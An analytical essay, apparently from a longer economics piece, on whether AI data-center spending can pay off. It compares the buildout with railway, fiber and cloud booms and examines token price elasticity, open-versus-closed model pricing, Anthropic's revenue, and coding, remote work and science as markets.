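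The railway companies had reason to build anyway. In 1843 the London and South Western Railway had the whole route from London to Southampton to itself. By 1850 a passenger could take the Great Western for the first 56 miles and join the South Western only for the last 32. Campbell and Turner calculate how much competition the established companies would have faced if they had merged but built nothing, and find that those that would have faced the most built the most. Companies with larger networks also earned higher returns in 1850, although the profit data cover only 17 companies. The railways were probably in the same trap as two technology companies that each build data centers because the other might.

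Investors in the railway boom of the 1830s did better. In *This time is different*, Odlyzko finds that they got a satisfactory return, though less than promoters had promised, and had to keep paying for construction for about six years after the initial excitement. Their lines connected the busiest places and had little competition. The technology was the same in both decades, so the usefulness of trains can't explain why one group of investors did well and the other didn't.

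Customers didn't gain everything that the investors lost, either. Some of the money went on duplicate railway lines, and the historian Mark Casson has estimated that a better-planned network could have given the same service with 25% to 35% less track and cost. Harford (2025) reports in *Are bubbles good, actually?* that Odlyzko considers it debatable whether the 1860s boom benefited society by more than investors lost. If hyperscalers duplicate one another's capacity, part of their loss could also be waste.

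### American fiber in the late 1990s

Telephone and internet companies spent more than $100 billion laying fiber-optic cable across the United States between 1998 and 2000, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025). They expected internet traffic to grow very fast. A widely repeated claim was that traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would have multiplied it about 2,000 times in three years. Odlyzko measured it and found it was roughly doubling every year, or growing about eightfold in three years.

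*The Capex Cycle* (2026), a research note comparing the telecom boom with AI, describes how companies laid more than 80 million miles of fiber, most of which probably went unused for years. Prices for long-distance capacity fell by about 90% on some measures. WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002 with $41 billion of debt, and Global Crossing with $12.4 billion. WorldCom had also hidden billions in costs, so competition alone doesn't explain its failure. But even honest and profitable suppliers lost their investors money. Shares in Cisco, which sold much of the networking equipment, fell 89% and didn't get back to their 2000 price until December 2025.

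There were never reliable figures for how much fiber was idle, so the year it filled up is unknown. If a tenth was in use and traffic doubled every year, the rest would have filled up in a little over three years. But new equipment kept increasing how much data each strand could carry, so the surplus lasted longer.

By then much of the fiber had new owners. In 2003 a Singaporean company paid $250 million for 61.5% of Global Crossing, valuing the whole business at about $400 million. Global Crossing had listed $22.4 billion of assets when it went bankrupt. Verizon bought what remained of WorldCom in 2006. An owner who pays 2% of the original price can make a profit at rates that would ruin the company that laid the cable, so customers pay less.

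### Cloud computing

Cloud computing did repay the companies that built it. Amazon began renting out servers in 2006 and has cut its prices more than 100 times since. In 2024 its cloud division made $39.8 billion in operating profit, more than half of Amazon's total, on revenue of $107.6 billion. Amazon added servers as customers arrived, so it never had to wait years for use to catch up, and it still owned the business when the profits came. It didn't publish the division's results until 2015, so outsiders can't tell exactly when the early spending paid off.

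Amazon's cloud business has had only a few large rivals, and its customers find it hard to leave because moving to another cloud means copying large amounts of data and often rewriting software. A model is easier to replace than a cloud provider, so cloud computing is a better precedent for the data center owners than for the labs. The precedent is imperfect even for the owners, because Amazon didn't have to spend several years' worth of revenue before most of its customers arrived.

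### How well these cases fit AI

Chips have much shorter lives than track or fiber, so a surplus lasting three years would use up more than half of a five-year chip's life. But those shorter lives would also end a surplus sooner. Suppose data centers can do twice as much work as customers want, and companies retire a fifth of the original chips each year. If they stop buying new ones, the surplus disappears in two and a half years even if demand doesn't grow. Prices could then recover, but half of the original chips would be gone. Society would also be left with less than it was after the railway boom, mainly the buildings and the power supply.

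The largest spenders are much richer than the telecom companies were. *The Capex Cycle* points out that today's spenders fund most of their building from profitable older businesses. This makes a wave of bankruptcies less likely, at least outside the neoclouds, but doesn't guarantee a return. The railways mostly avoided bankruptcy, but their shareholders still lost two thirds of their money. Rich companies can also keep competing at a loss for longer, which is good for customers.

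Capacity is currently scarce, and labs that can't serve all their customers have little reason to cut prices to win more. This is a good explanation for why the price war in the Anthropic example hasn't happened. But railways were also busy before their boom. Between 1842 and 1846 the ten largest companies increased their receipts by 42% with only 25% more track, and most of the large companies raised their dividends substantially. Dividends kept rising until 1847, two years after share prices began to fall. So strong revenue today doesn't rule out a surplus of capacity in 2028.

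Frontier labs have also kept their prices well above open models' prices. In September, according to Mozilla, the best open model was three points behind the best closed one on a leading index and cost 60% as much. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, explains that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. But if training costs keep growing at the rate Raffel cites, each new lead will cost far more than the last, and customers will have to pay more for a lead that may not last any longer.

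## Whether buyers pay for better models and buy more when prices fall

If AI's usefulness is levelling off, lower prices should bring little extra use, and customers should stop paying more for better models. For new markets to pay for the buildout, the opposite has to happen. If competition passes the gains to customers, use should grow quickly but spending should not. Economists have begun to measure these responses, mostly with data from companies that route requests to many models.

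### Elasticity and the Jevons paradox

The price elasticity of demand, *e*, is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%. If the price of a token falls by 90% and *e* stays constant, customers buy 10^e times as many tokens at a tenth of the price, so their spending is multiplied by 10^(e−1).

| Elasticity | Tokens bought after a 90% price cut | Spending after a 90% price cut | Spending after a thousandfold price cut |
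|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.3 times | 0.63 times | 0.25 times |
| 1.1 | 12.6 times | 1.26 times | 2 times |
| 1.5 | 31.6 times | 3.16 times | 32 times |

An elasticity slightly above 1 therefore does little to help pay for data centers. At 1.1, prices would have to fall about a thousandfold for spending to double.

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal, because people would find so many new uses for cheaper steam power. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. In January 2025 an efficient model from the Chinese company DeepSeek caused Nvidia to lose $589 billion in market value in a day, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied that the paradox had struck again. Wing's *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* argues that he was right, since Nvidia's order book had doubled to $1 trillion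 eighteen months later. But those orders come from companies building data centers, so they show only what those companies expect customers to buy.

The effect on data centers depends on why the price fell. If each token needs less computing, customers' total computing use changes by the same factor as their spending. At an elasticity of 0.8, a 90% price cut of this kind would leave 37% of the chips idle. If a lab cuts its profit margin instead, each token needs as much computing as before, so any extra use keeps more chips busy even if the lab's revenue falls.

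### Estimates of the elasticity

The most careful estimate comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected prices and daily token counts from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection. They also used Microsoft Azure records of how much each business customer used each model from July 2023 to June 2025. Two of the four economists work at Microsoft, and a third also works for Amazon. They measured quality with the Intelligence Index, a combination of eight benchmarks from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

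Comparing use across different models makes customers seem less sensitive to price than they are, because better models cost more and also attract more use. *State of AI* (2026), a study of more than 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, compared models this way and called demand inelastic. According to BestHub's summary of the study, *What 1,000 Trillion Tokens Reveal About the Rise of Open‑Source LLMs*, a 10% lower price was associated with 0.5% to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of about 0.06. Demirer and colleagues got 0.55 when they compared models without adjusting for quality.

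They then compared companies that run the same open-weight model. These hosts charge different prices for it. The calculation is roughly

log(tokens) = −e · log(price) + speed, delay and context length + model-day effects + host effects

The model-day effects remove anything that changed demand for a model at every host on the same day, such as good publicity. The host effects remove lasting differences between hosts, such as reputation. The remaining variation shows how a host's token volume changes when its price falls relative to other hosts of the same model. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 1.11 from 32,539 daily observations.

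The standard error is 0.22, so the 95% range runs from about 0.7 to 1.5. A 90% price cut would halve spending at the bottom of that range and more than triple it at the top.

The estimate is also too high for the whole market, because a host that cuts its price takes customers from other hosts. Suppose ten hosts each sell 100 million tokens a day. One cuts its price by 10% and sells 111 million, but 9 million of the extra 11 million come from its competitors. That host's elasticity is about 1.1. Across the market, the average price has fallen by about 1% and sales have risen by only 0.2%, so the elasticity is 0.2. OpenRouter's software also sends more requests to cheaper hosts unless the customer picks a host, so part of the response to a price cut is automatic. Demirer and colleagues therefore conclude that falling prices probably don't raise total spending in the short run.

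Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published a version of the paper in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026 that uses only the OpenRouter data. Its abstract lists four findings instead of six, and the elasticity isn't one of them. They had already called the estimate preliminary in the working paper, and it is better to treat it that way.

### Paying for quality

The evidence that customers want better models is stronger. The cheapest price for a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, but the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid hardly changed. In 2025 it stayed near $1 per million tokens of input and between $2 and $4 per million tokens of output. Customers used the savings to move to better models. The median quality of the tokens they bought, measured by the Intelligence Index on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 at the end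 of the year.

In December 2025 the top model scored above 0.7, but 90% of tokens on OpenRouter came from models that scored about 0.6 or less. The average score was 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation, which fits Raffel's argument that a good-enough model satisfies many users. Prices varied even more than quality. Customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for help with search engine rankings, but only $0.16 for legal work, where mistakes can be expensive. A task's difficulty is evidently a poor guide to what OpenRouter customers will pay for it.

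Sellers charge about 3.9% more for each extra point on the index (here out of 100), so a ten-point improvement raises the price by almost half. If every point represented the same gain in quality, customers would be paying more for each new improvement than for the last, the opposite of saturation. But Demirer and colleagues warn that a step from 20 to 21 and a step from 60 to 61 may not be equal improvements. These are also asking prices, and many expensive models get little use.

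*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked daily use on OpenRouter around three model releases in early 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of rival models barely changed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was fast and cheap but not among the most capable models, and it seemed to bring in new use without taking any from its rivals.

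Later releases mostly followed the same pattern. Claude 4 Sonnet replaced much of the use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and was priced almost the same, so it probably brought in little extra money in its first weeks, though it may have kept customers from leaving. Only one major release, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, was followed by unusually fast growth in total use on OpenRouter, and it was free in a popular coding app. On this evidence, low prices attracted new work faster than better quality did.

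The comparisons behind that conclusion cover only about 20 days on either side of a release, but a company that trusts a new model enough to give it a whole programming job may take months to reorganize the work around it. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to September 2026.

### Why closed models kept most of the money

Demirer and colleagues find that open-weight models cost about 87% less than closed models with the same index score (rounded to 90% in the journal version), or between 85% and 91% less depending on what else they adjust for. Most customers still didn't move to open models in 2025, though a price gap that large should have led them to.

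Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied model use on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Closed models cost roughly six times as much as open ones, yet accounted for about 80% of tokens and 96% of revenue. After adjusting for price and test scores, they estimate that open models were used 63% to 88% less than closed ones. For example, Alibaba's open Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science and programming tests and cost $0.18 per million tokens against $2.00, but GPT-4.1 was used far more.

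They list possible reasons without testing them. Some are good reasons to pay more:

- The tests may miss things that customers care about, such as reliability or style.
- Moving to another model means rewriting instructions that work well with the old one.
- A large supplier is easier to hold responsible when something goes wrong.

Others are closer to mistakes or habits. Buyers may not have heard of a better model, may think a well-known brand is safer for their careers, or may wrongly believe that using an open model makes their data public. Labs can keep charging for the first kind of advantage, but the second kind could disappear as buyers learn more. Habit seems strong in the Azure data, where about half of the companies used only one model in a given month and most of the rest gave more than 90% of their work to one model.

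Nagle and Yue calculate that customers would cut the average price they pay by about 70% if they replaced every closed model that had a cheaper and better open alternative. Across the whole 2025 market for model access, which they put at $35.1 billion, customers would save about $24.8 billion. They present this as a gain that customers are missing, but it is also revenue that the labs could lose. The estimate assumes that test scores accurately measure model quality, and it extends a very small sample to the whole market.

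Many customers have since moved. Vercel, which hosts web applications, publishes monthly figures for its AI Gateway, a service much like OpenRouter. The table combines figures from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) with the August figures from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026).

| 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
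|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | – |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

Open models' share of tokens on Vercel had passed 70% by October, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026). The investor Tunguz put it at 69.1% on OpenRouter in the summer. So Nagle and Yue's finding that closed models had 80% is out of date, at least on these two platforms. Shares there can change quickly in either direction. Demirer and colleagues found that open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% in December.

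Spending has shifted much less than token use. In August, closed models still took 86% of spending on Vercel's gateway with 44% of the tokens, so their tokens cost almost eight times as much on average as open models' tokens. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* reports that Anthropic received 65.1% of spending in July, and that its tokens cost 4.4 times the average of all other labs' tokens, up from 3.4 times in June. Many customers clearly think the best models are worth much more for some of their work.

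At August's average prices, a customer who moved $100 of work from closed to open models would pay about $13, if the work took the same number of tokens. That is close to the roughly $15 Anthropic spends to serve each $100 of sales, so a large shift to open models would hurt the labs much more than it would reduce the need for chips.

### How much each improvement is worth

Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, describe the demand for quality with a formula that economists call an inverse demand function, because it gives the price from the quantity sold:

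p(t, q) = ω·f(q) − δ·t

Here p is the price of a token, t is the number of tokens sold, q is the model's quality, and ω and δ are positive constants. The first part, ω·f(q), is the most any customer would pay for a token of that quality. The second part lowers the price as t rises, because selling more tokens means reaching customers who want them less.

Hao and Merrill assume that each customer has a minimum quality below which they won't pay, much like the entry threshold of a task. As quality rises, the model passes more of these minimums. They assume that the number of customers whose minimum lies near a given quality is proportional to 1/q^(1+γ), which gives

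f(q) = (1 − q^−γ) / γ

or the natural logarithm of q when γ is 0. The parameter γ sets how quickly the supply of new customers thins out:

| γ | f at q = 2 | f at q = 4 | f at q = 8 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | none |
| −0.77 | 0.92 | 2.48 | 5.14 | none |
| 0 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.08 | none |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 1 |

At γ = −1, every extra unit of quality adds the same value. At γ = 0, each doubling of quality adds the same value, so improvements are still worth having but become harder to pay for. At any γ above 0, value has a fixed limit however good the models get, which is saturation in the strict sense. Ignoring computing costs, a seller's maximum revenue rises with the square of f. Raising quality from 2 to 4 would quadruple that revenue if γ is 0, but if γ is 1, no improvement beyond 2 could more than quadruple it.

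The formula also implies that price cuts raise total spending on tokens only until the price falls to half the most that anyone would pay. Below that, only better models can raise spending. With a straight-line demand curve, the elasticity is the price divided by the gap between the price and that maximum, so it is 1 when the price is half the maximum and 0.11 when the price is a tenth of it. This depends on demand being a straight line, which Hao and Merrill don't test.

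They don't estimate γ from customers' behavior either. Like Wachter and Wachter, they start from the spending and work out what would justify it. Using Epoch AI's figures, they assume that the computing used for training grows fivefold a year. A γ of about −0.77 would justify that growth, so further improvements would have to be worth almost as much as earlier ones. If γ is 0, which they consider a reasonable default, then by their formula spending on training should grow at most 4.11-fold a year, so they conclude that the labs are scaling up too fast.

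That conclusion is fragile. Hao and Merrill's formula applies to spending in dollars, and on the same figures a dollar buys 1.37 times as much computing each year. Fivefold growth in computing would take only about 3.65 times the spending, which is within the limit for a γ of 0. The limit is also an upper bound, so growth below it could still be too fast. Hao and Merrill assume a single seller with no competitors. If rivals offered similar models, a lab would collect less of the value of each improvement, whatever γ is.

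### What the estimates can't see

Day-to-day price changes can only show how people adjust work they already give to AI, because companies don't build new products in response to a brief price drop at one host. A sustained fall in prices might lead a hospital to use AI to read scans, but the hospital would first have to redesign how its staff work, get regulatory approval and settle who is liable for errors. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis use this example in a passage quoted by the blogger asator in *KI ist anders*. They expect AI to spread faster than electricity did, because customers already have the internet and computers they need, but they expect reorganizing work to remain slow.

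The data also come from a small and unusual part of the market. Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter made up between 0.3% and 1.06% of the market in 2025, depending on the method. Nearly half of its tokens were used for programming, and many of its customers are start-ups. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) ranks independent developers as the most price-sensitive customers and companies with AI built into their products as much less sensitive, though it gives no estimates. If that ranking is right, demand may be less elastic in the whole market than on OpenRouter. OpenRouter customers also change models more easily than most, so Nagle and Yue think the wider market used open models even less than their figures suggest.

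Token counts are a poor measure of how much work AI does, because agents reread their own earlier work at almost every step. An agent that takes 50 steps and adds 2,000 tokens to its record at each one would process 2.55 million tokens to produce 100,000 tokens of new material. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that its weekly tokens rose from 5.4 trillion at the start of December 2025 to 250 trillion in late November 2026, about 46 times as many. Over the same period, the share sent by agents rose from 19% to 79%.

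Sellers give large discounts on reread tokens. If the discount were 90%, the agent's bill would equal that for 345,000 ordinary tokens. The agent uses 25 times as many tokens as software that handles the new material only once, and at that discount its average price per token would be 86% lower. Someone who saw only total tokens and spending would calculate a price elasticity of 1.6, even though no seller had cut a price. OpenRouter's historical data don't record these discounts, so Demirer and colleagues left them out of their average prices.

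Monthly totals have a similar problem. In May 2026, customers of Vercel's gateway paid almost 20% more per token than in April and bought 20% more tokens, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026). The higher prices presumably didn't cause the extra use. The gateway was gaining work for other reasons, and customers were choosing more expensive models. Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) reports that the average price fell by 23.2% in August, the same month that open models passed half of all tokens. An average can fall because customers choose cheaper models, even if no model's price changes.

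### What a long-run estimate would need

The buildout depends on the long-run elasticity, which measures how much more customers buy when prices stay low for years. Fradkin distinguishes it from the short-run elasticity but estimates neither, and Demirer and colleagues estimate only the short-run one. They note that the enormous growth in token use is consistent with a large long-run response. Better models, wider awareness and agents that reread their work could also explain the growth.

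To separate these, a researcher would need a large price cut that wasn't caused by a change in demand, and at least a year or two of data afterward. The data would have to include people who started using AI because of the cut, cover the seller's other models, and measure spending or finished tasks instead of tokens. OpenAI's 80% cut to the price of GPT-5.6 Luna in July 2026 comes close. OpenAI has to sell five times as many Luna tokens to earn the same revenue as before, and more if some of the new use comes from customers who would otherwise have paid for the more expensive Sol. OpenAI has the records to check this, but it would have to compare Luna with a similar model whose price didn't change, and rivals' prices kept changing too.

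Total spending gives a very rough long-run estimate of the elasticity. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in OpenRouter, estimated that businesses' yearly spending on access to models rose from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle of the year. The price of GPT-4's level of quality was falling about 5.6-fold every six months. If falling prices caused all of the growth in spending, the elasticity was about 1.5, or about 1.8 if prices fell only tenfold a year, the rate Sam Altman gives.

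Either figure would be very good news for the builders, since at 1.5 another tenfold fall in prices would more than triple spending. But this calculation attributes all the growth in those six months to lower prices, even though much better coding models were released in the same period. An elasticity of 0.8 and strong demand for better models could have produced the same growth, and in that case cheaper tokens alone would reduce total spending.

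## Coding as a new market, and the candidates for the next one

Coding gives some idea of how much companies will pay once they have reorganized their work around AI, which daily price changes can't show. It is the only new kind of AI work whose sales have already grown from almost nothing to tens of billions of dollars a year. Anthropic's accounts are the best record of that growth.

### Anthropic's revenue

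Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023 and $386 million in 2024, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about the company's first prospectus. *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, has later revenue figures from the amended filing. Subtracting the published quarters from the published totals gives revenue for the second and fourth quarters of 2025.

| Period | Revenue | Growth on the quarter before |
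|---|---|---|
| 2024, whole year | $0.386 billion | – |
| 2025, first quarter | $0.376 billion | – |
| 2025, second quarter | $0.787 billion | 109% |
| 2025, third quarter | $1.382 billion | 76% |
| 2025, fourth quarter | $2.040 billion | 48% |
| 2026, first quarter | $4.731 billion | 132% |
| 2026, second quarter | $11.555 billion | 144% |
| 2026, third quarter | $16.956 billion | 47% |

Growth fell to almost the same rate at the end of 2025, and revenue then more than doubled in each of the next two quarters, so the latest slowdown looks less alarming. Price cuts explain little of it. Growth would have been about 52% even if Anthropic had kept the $600 million that Nolan says it gave up in price cuts and discounts.

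Growth seems to have picked up since, as Mowshowitz expected. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026), $10 billion more than at the end of September (TMTPost, *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元*, 2026). That is a 14% rise in one month, and three such months would make another quarter of about 48% growth. One month isn't much to go on, and Anthropic warns investors that growth will slow, possibly by a lot, as the market matures.

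Customers who pay by use supplied $26.3 billion, or 79%, of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscribers supplied the other $6.9 billion. Sacra's figures don't separate businesses from individuals, but individuals mostly buy subscriptions, so nearly all the pay-by-use money probably comes from businesses. Before the accounts came out, Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* estimated that businesses supplied about 80% of revenue.

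Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from a small group of customers. About 11,900 of them spent at least $100,000 each in the year to September, and together they paid $26.1 billion, or 74% of the total, an average of $2.2 million each. The other 40 million or so customers paid an average of about $230. The five largest supplied a quarter of revenue over the nine months (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), but Sacra's figures put their share at 21% in the third quarter, so Anthropic depends on them a little less than it did.

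Existing customers have also increased their spending. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that a group of customers paid about nine times what the same group had paid a year earlier. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO*, cautions against expecting another ninefold rise because these customers started small.

Some of this revenue may not last. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of it, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found were breaking its rules. Fried (2026) reports in *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* that some outside experts think much of that was distillation, in which customers query a model a huge number of times to train a cheaper competitor on its answers.

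### How much of it is coding

Anthropic's latest published figure for coding is from February 2026, when it announced that Claude Code's annualized revenue had passed $2.5 billion, more than double the level at the start of the year (Anthropic, 2026). Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) puts the whole company's annualized revenue at $14 billion that month, so Claude Code supplied about 18% of it.

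That 18% is too low as a measure of all coding. Many programmers use Claude through other companies' tools, which buy access from Anthropic by the token, and Claude Code's figure probably leaves out that revenue.

Businesses spent $34 billion on AI coding this year, according to *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026). Two companies have 70% of that market, and one company's coding assistant has most of it. Earlier in the year, PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) put Claude Code's share of business spending on coding at 54%. At that share, Anthropic would get about $18 billion. Its total revenue for 2026 should be roughly $53 billion if the fourth quarter only matches October's pace, so coding would be about a third of it.

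If coding were only a third of Anthropic's revenue, the company would already earn twice as much from other work. That seems inconsistent with Parekh, who credits its growth to Claude Code and its office agent, Claude Cowork, and with Morningstar's analysts, who called Claude Code the biggest driver. The $34 billion may count only coding products and leave out tokens that companies buy directly and use for programming. Almost half of the tokens on OpenRouter in 2025 were used for programming. If half of Anthropic's October revenue came from coding, its coding revenue would be about $40 billion a year. If Anthropic had the same 54% share of the market, the whole market would be about $75 billion a year. So $34 billion is a low estimate of the market, and $75 billion is a plausible high one.

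### Why coding came first

A computer can check much of a programmer's work. If an agent changes a program and a test fails, the agent can detect the failure within seconds and try again without asking anyone, whereas it may take months to learn whether a marketing plan it drafted was any good. Automatic checking also helped in training, because companies could reward a model for code that worked.

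Mistakes in code are also easy to undo, because programmers keep every earlier version of their files. They already reviewed one another's changes before agents arrived. So a company could let an agent attempt a job without inventing a new way to supervise it.

Lorica writes that software developers have been unusually keen adopters of AI, and repeats an old warning from venture capitalists that a company's first customers often don't resemble the rest of the market. Programmers could install the tools and fix problems themselves, and their time is expensive. A $200 monthly subscription pays for itself if it saves two hours for an engineer who costs a company $100 an hour, but it has to save eight hours for an assistant who costs $25 an hour.

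Cheaper software may also increase the amount of software that people want. Lorica contrasts this with insurance claims. An insurer with 10,000 claims a month won't get more claims by handling each one faster, so its spending on claims is likely to shrink as AI takes over. A company that can build software for a tenth of the old cost may build the dozen internal tools it could never afford. This difference matters to AI sellers because token prices keep falling, and their revenue grows only if use grows faster than prices fall.

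Some work is unlike insurance claims, though. A small business that never paid a lawyer to read its contracts may start checking all of them once each check costs a few dollars. It is hard to predict which jobs have this kind of hidden demand.

### Caps on AI spending

The main sign of a limit in coding is that companies have started to restrict what their engineers spend on AI. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows chips and AI, reports that Uber used up a year's budget for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in four months. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* notes that some organizations have already pulled back because of the cost.

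Price increases explain the timing. In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models at higher prices and moved business customers from heavy discounts to full token prices, according to Willison's *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*. Customers' bills grew quickly, and their finance departments noticed. Some of Anthropic's 144% growth in the second quarter therefore probably came from charging more for the same work.

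Some usage was also wasteful. An employee at Meta built a dashboard that ranked the company's 250 heaviest users of AI, and SemiAnalysis describes people leaving agents to do research for hours to raise their ranking. Meta's staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and the top user used about 280 billion. At an illustrative price of 50 cents per million tokens, that would be $30 million for the company and $140,000 for one person. The dashboard was shut down two days after the press reported on it.

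Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes a consultant who said a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. This widely repeated story is harder to believe, because Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter averaged less than $4 billion a month, so that one customer would have supplied about 13% of an average month's revenue.

A cap on token spending doesn't by itself show saturation. Suppose an engineer's time costs $100 an hour. The first $200 of tokens each month saves ten hours, and another $800 saves five more. The company should cap spending at $200, because the next $800 saves only $500 worth of time. If token prices then halve, the first batch costs $100 and the second costs $400, so both are worth buying and the sensible cap rises to $500. If coding were saturated, the extra tokens would save no time, and the company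 wouldn't raise the cap at any price.

Engineers who keep hitting their caps want more AI than their employers will pay for, which is closer to ordinary budgeting than to saturation. Companies set many of these budgets before anyone knew what agents could do. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $81 billion at the end of October, after the complaints about cost had begun. Fried reports that half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, and that payments to Anthropic made up less than 0.1% of these companies' total expenses in the third quarter.

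Even so, caps are bad for the labs that charge the most, because an engineer with a fixed allowance has a good reason to give routine work to a cheap model and save the expensive one for hard problems. Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential" and rising. If they switch, the chips still get used, but Anthropic loses the revenue.

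Lorica also reports that models released in the six months before September supplied more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Customers content with last year's quality would have had little reason to switch so quickly, so coding hasn't yet reached its quality ceiling for most of them. But Anthropic also has to keep producing new models to keep its revenue. PitchBook puts the half-life of a benchmark lead at six to twelve months, and warns that Anthropic's revenue could narrow if coding levels off before the company finds other markets.

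### Paid remote work

The largest candidate for the next market is office work that people can do entirely on a computer. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tested how much of this work AI agents could do, using 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers for, such as animations, building designs and data analysis. Each agent got the client's instructions and files. People then compared its work with the freelancer's, and the index is the share of projects in which they judged the agent's version at least as good.

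The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out, completing six of 240 projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score therefore roughly doubled from one group of models to the next.

The rise is enough to change whether agents are worth paying for. In the earlier example, a job costs $400 and checking an agent's attempt costs $60. An agent that succeeds 2.5% of the time saves an average of $10, which doesn't cover the checking. At 21% it saves $84, which leaves $24 to pay for the agent. At 41.3% it saves $165, which leaves $105. On those assumptions, agents became worth using for freelance projects in about a year, though a client still wouldn't pay more than about a quarter of the freelancer's fee for each attempt.

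There are reasons not to read 41.3% as the share of remote work that AI can take over. The index gives every project equal weight, so a small logo counts as much as a long animation. Clients wrote the instructions for strangers to follow, while much office work depends on knowing a company's habits or asking a colleague what he meant. An agent that fails 59% of the time also needs someone qualified to spot the failures, and often the only person who can do that is the worker it was supposed to replace.

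Spending on this kind of work is still small. In *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026), Rijo reports that business users of Claude who don't write code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. At $900 a year each, it would take about 38 million such users to match a $34 billion coding market. More people are trying AI for this work, though. Claude Cowork launched in preview in January 2026, and Anthropic says its early adoption outpaced Claude Code's at the same age. That comparison doesn't measure revenue, and Cowork launched to millions of people who already knew Claude.

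The law firm Kirkland & Ellis plans to spend $100 million this year, and $500 million overall, on building its own legal AI tools, according to Evans (2026). Part of that money will pay for its own engineers, so AI companies won't get all of it. The same newsletter links to an article on why it is hard to sell AI to lawyers. Sacra cites a better example of what the work could be worth. The accounting firm PwC reported cutting an insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days.

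One limit outside the model is that agents have to work inside other companies' software, and those companies may not cooperate. The Information, a technology news site, reported in March 2026 that Slack, Workday and LinkedIn were resisting their customers' AI agents. A company that charges per employee for its software has a reason to resist agents that let its customers employ fewer people.

AI companies can also put off their own customers by entering these markets. Sacra notes that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic released a competing legal product. The switch didn't change total spending on AI, but it means a lab's revenue from a new market won't simply add to what it already earns.

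### Science and drug development

*AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and nearly half used it every day.

However, the time they saved was mostly in parts of research that were not slowing them down. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. A biologist who gets 50 good ideas a month but can test only five would have little reason to pay for a model that suggests 100.

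Nobody publishes a figure for what scientists spend on AI, and Sacra notes that Anthropic hasn't disclosed any significant revenue from research. Anthropic did describe one project, in September 2026, in which about 950 Claude agents searched biological datasets for 21 hours, used 210 million tokens and helped identify an enzyme system whose function is still under investigation. Even at $50 per million tokens, the price Anthropic charges for output from Fable 5.1, its most expensive general model, the project would have cost $10,500. Scientists would have to run more than three million such projects a year to match the $34 billion that businesses spend on coding.

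Saved time could be worth more. At an illustrative $60 an hour, saving seven hours a week would be worth about $19,000 a year per scientist, or $19 billion for a million scientists. AI companies would collect only part of that, and many scientists work for universities that don't pay their staff by the hour and wouldn't have the money to pay for the time saved.

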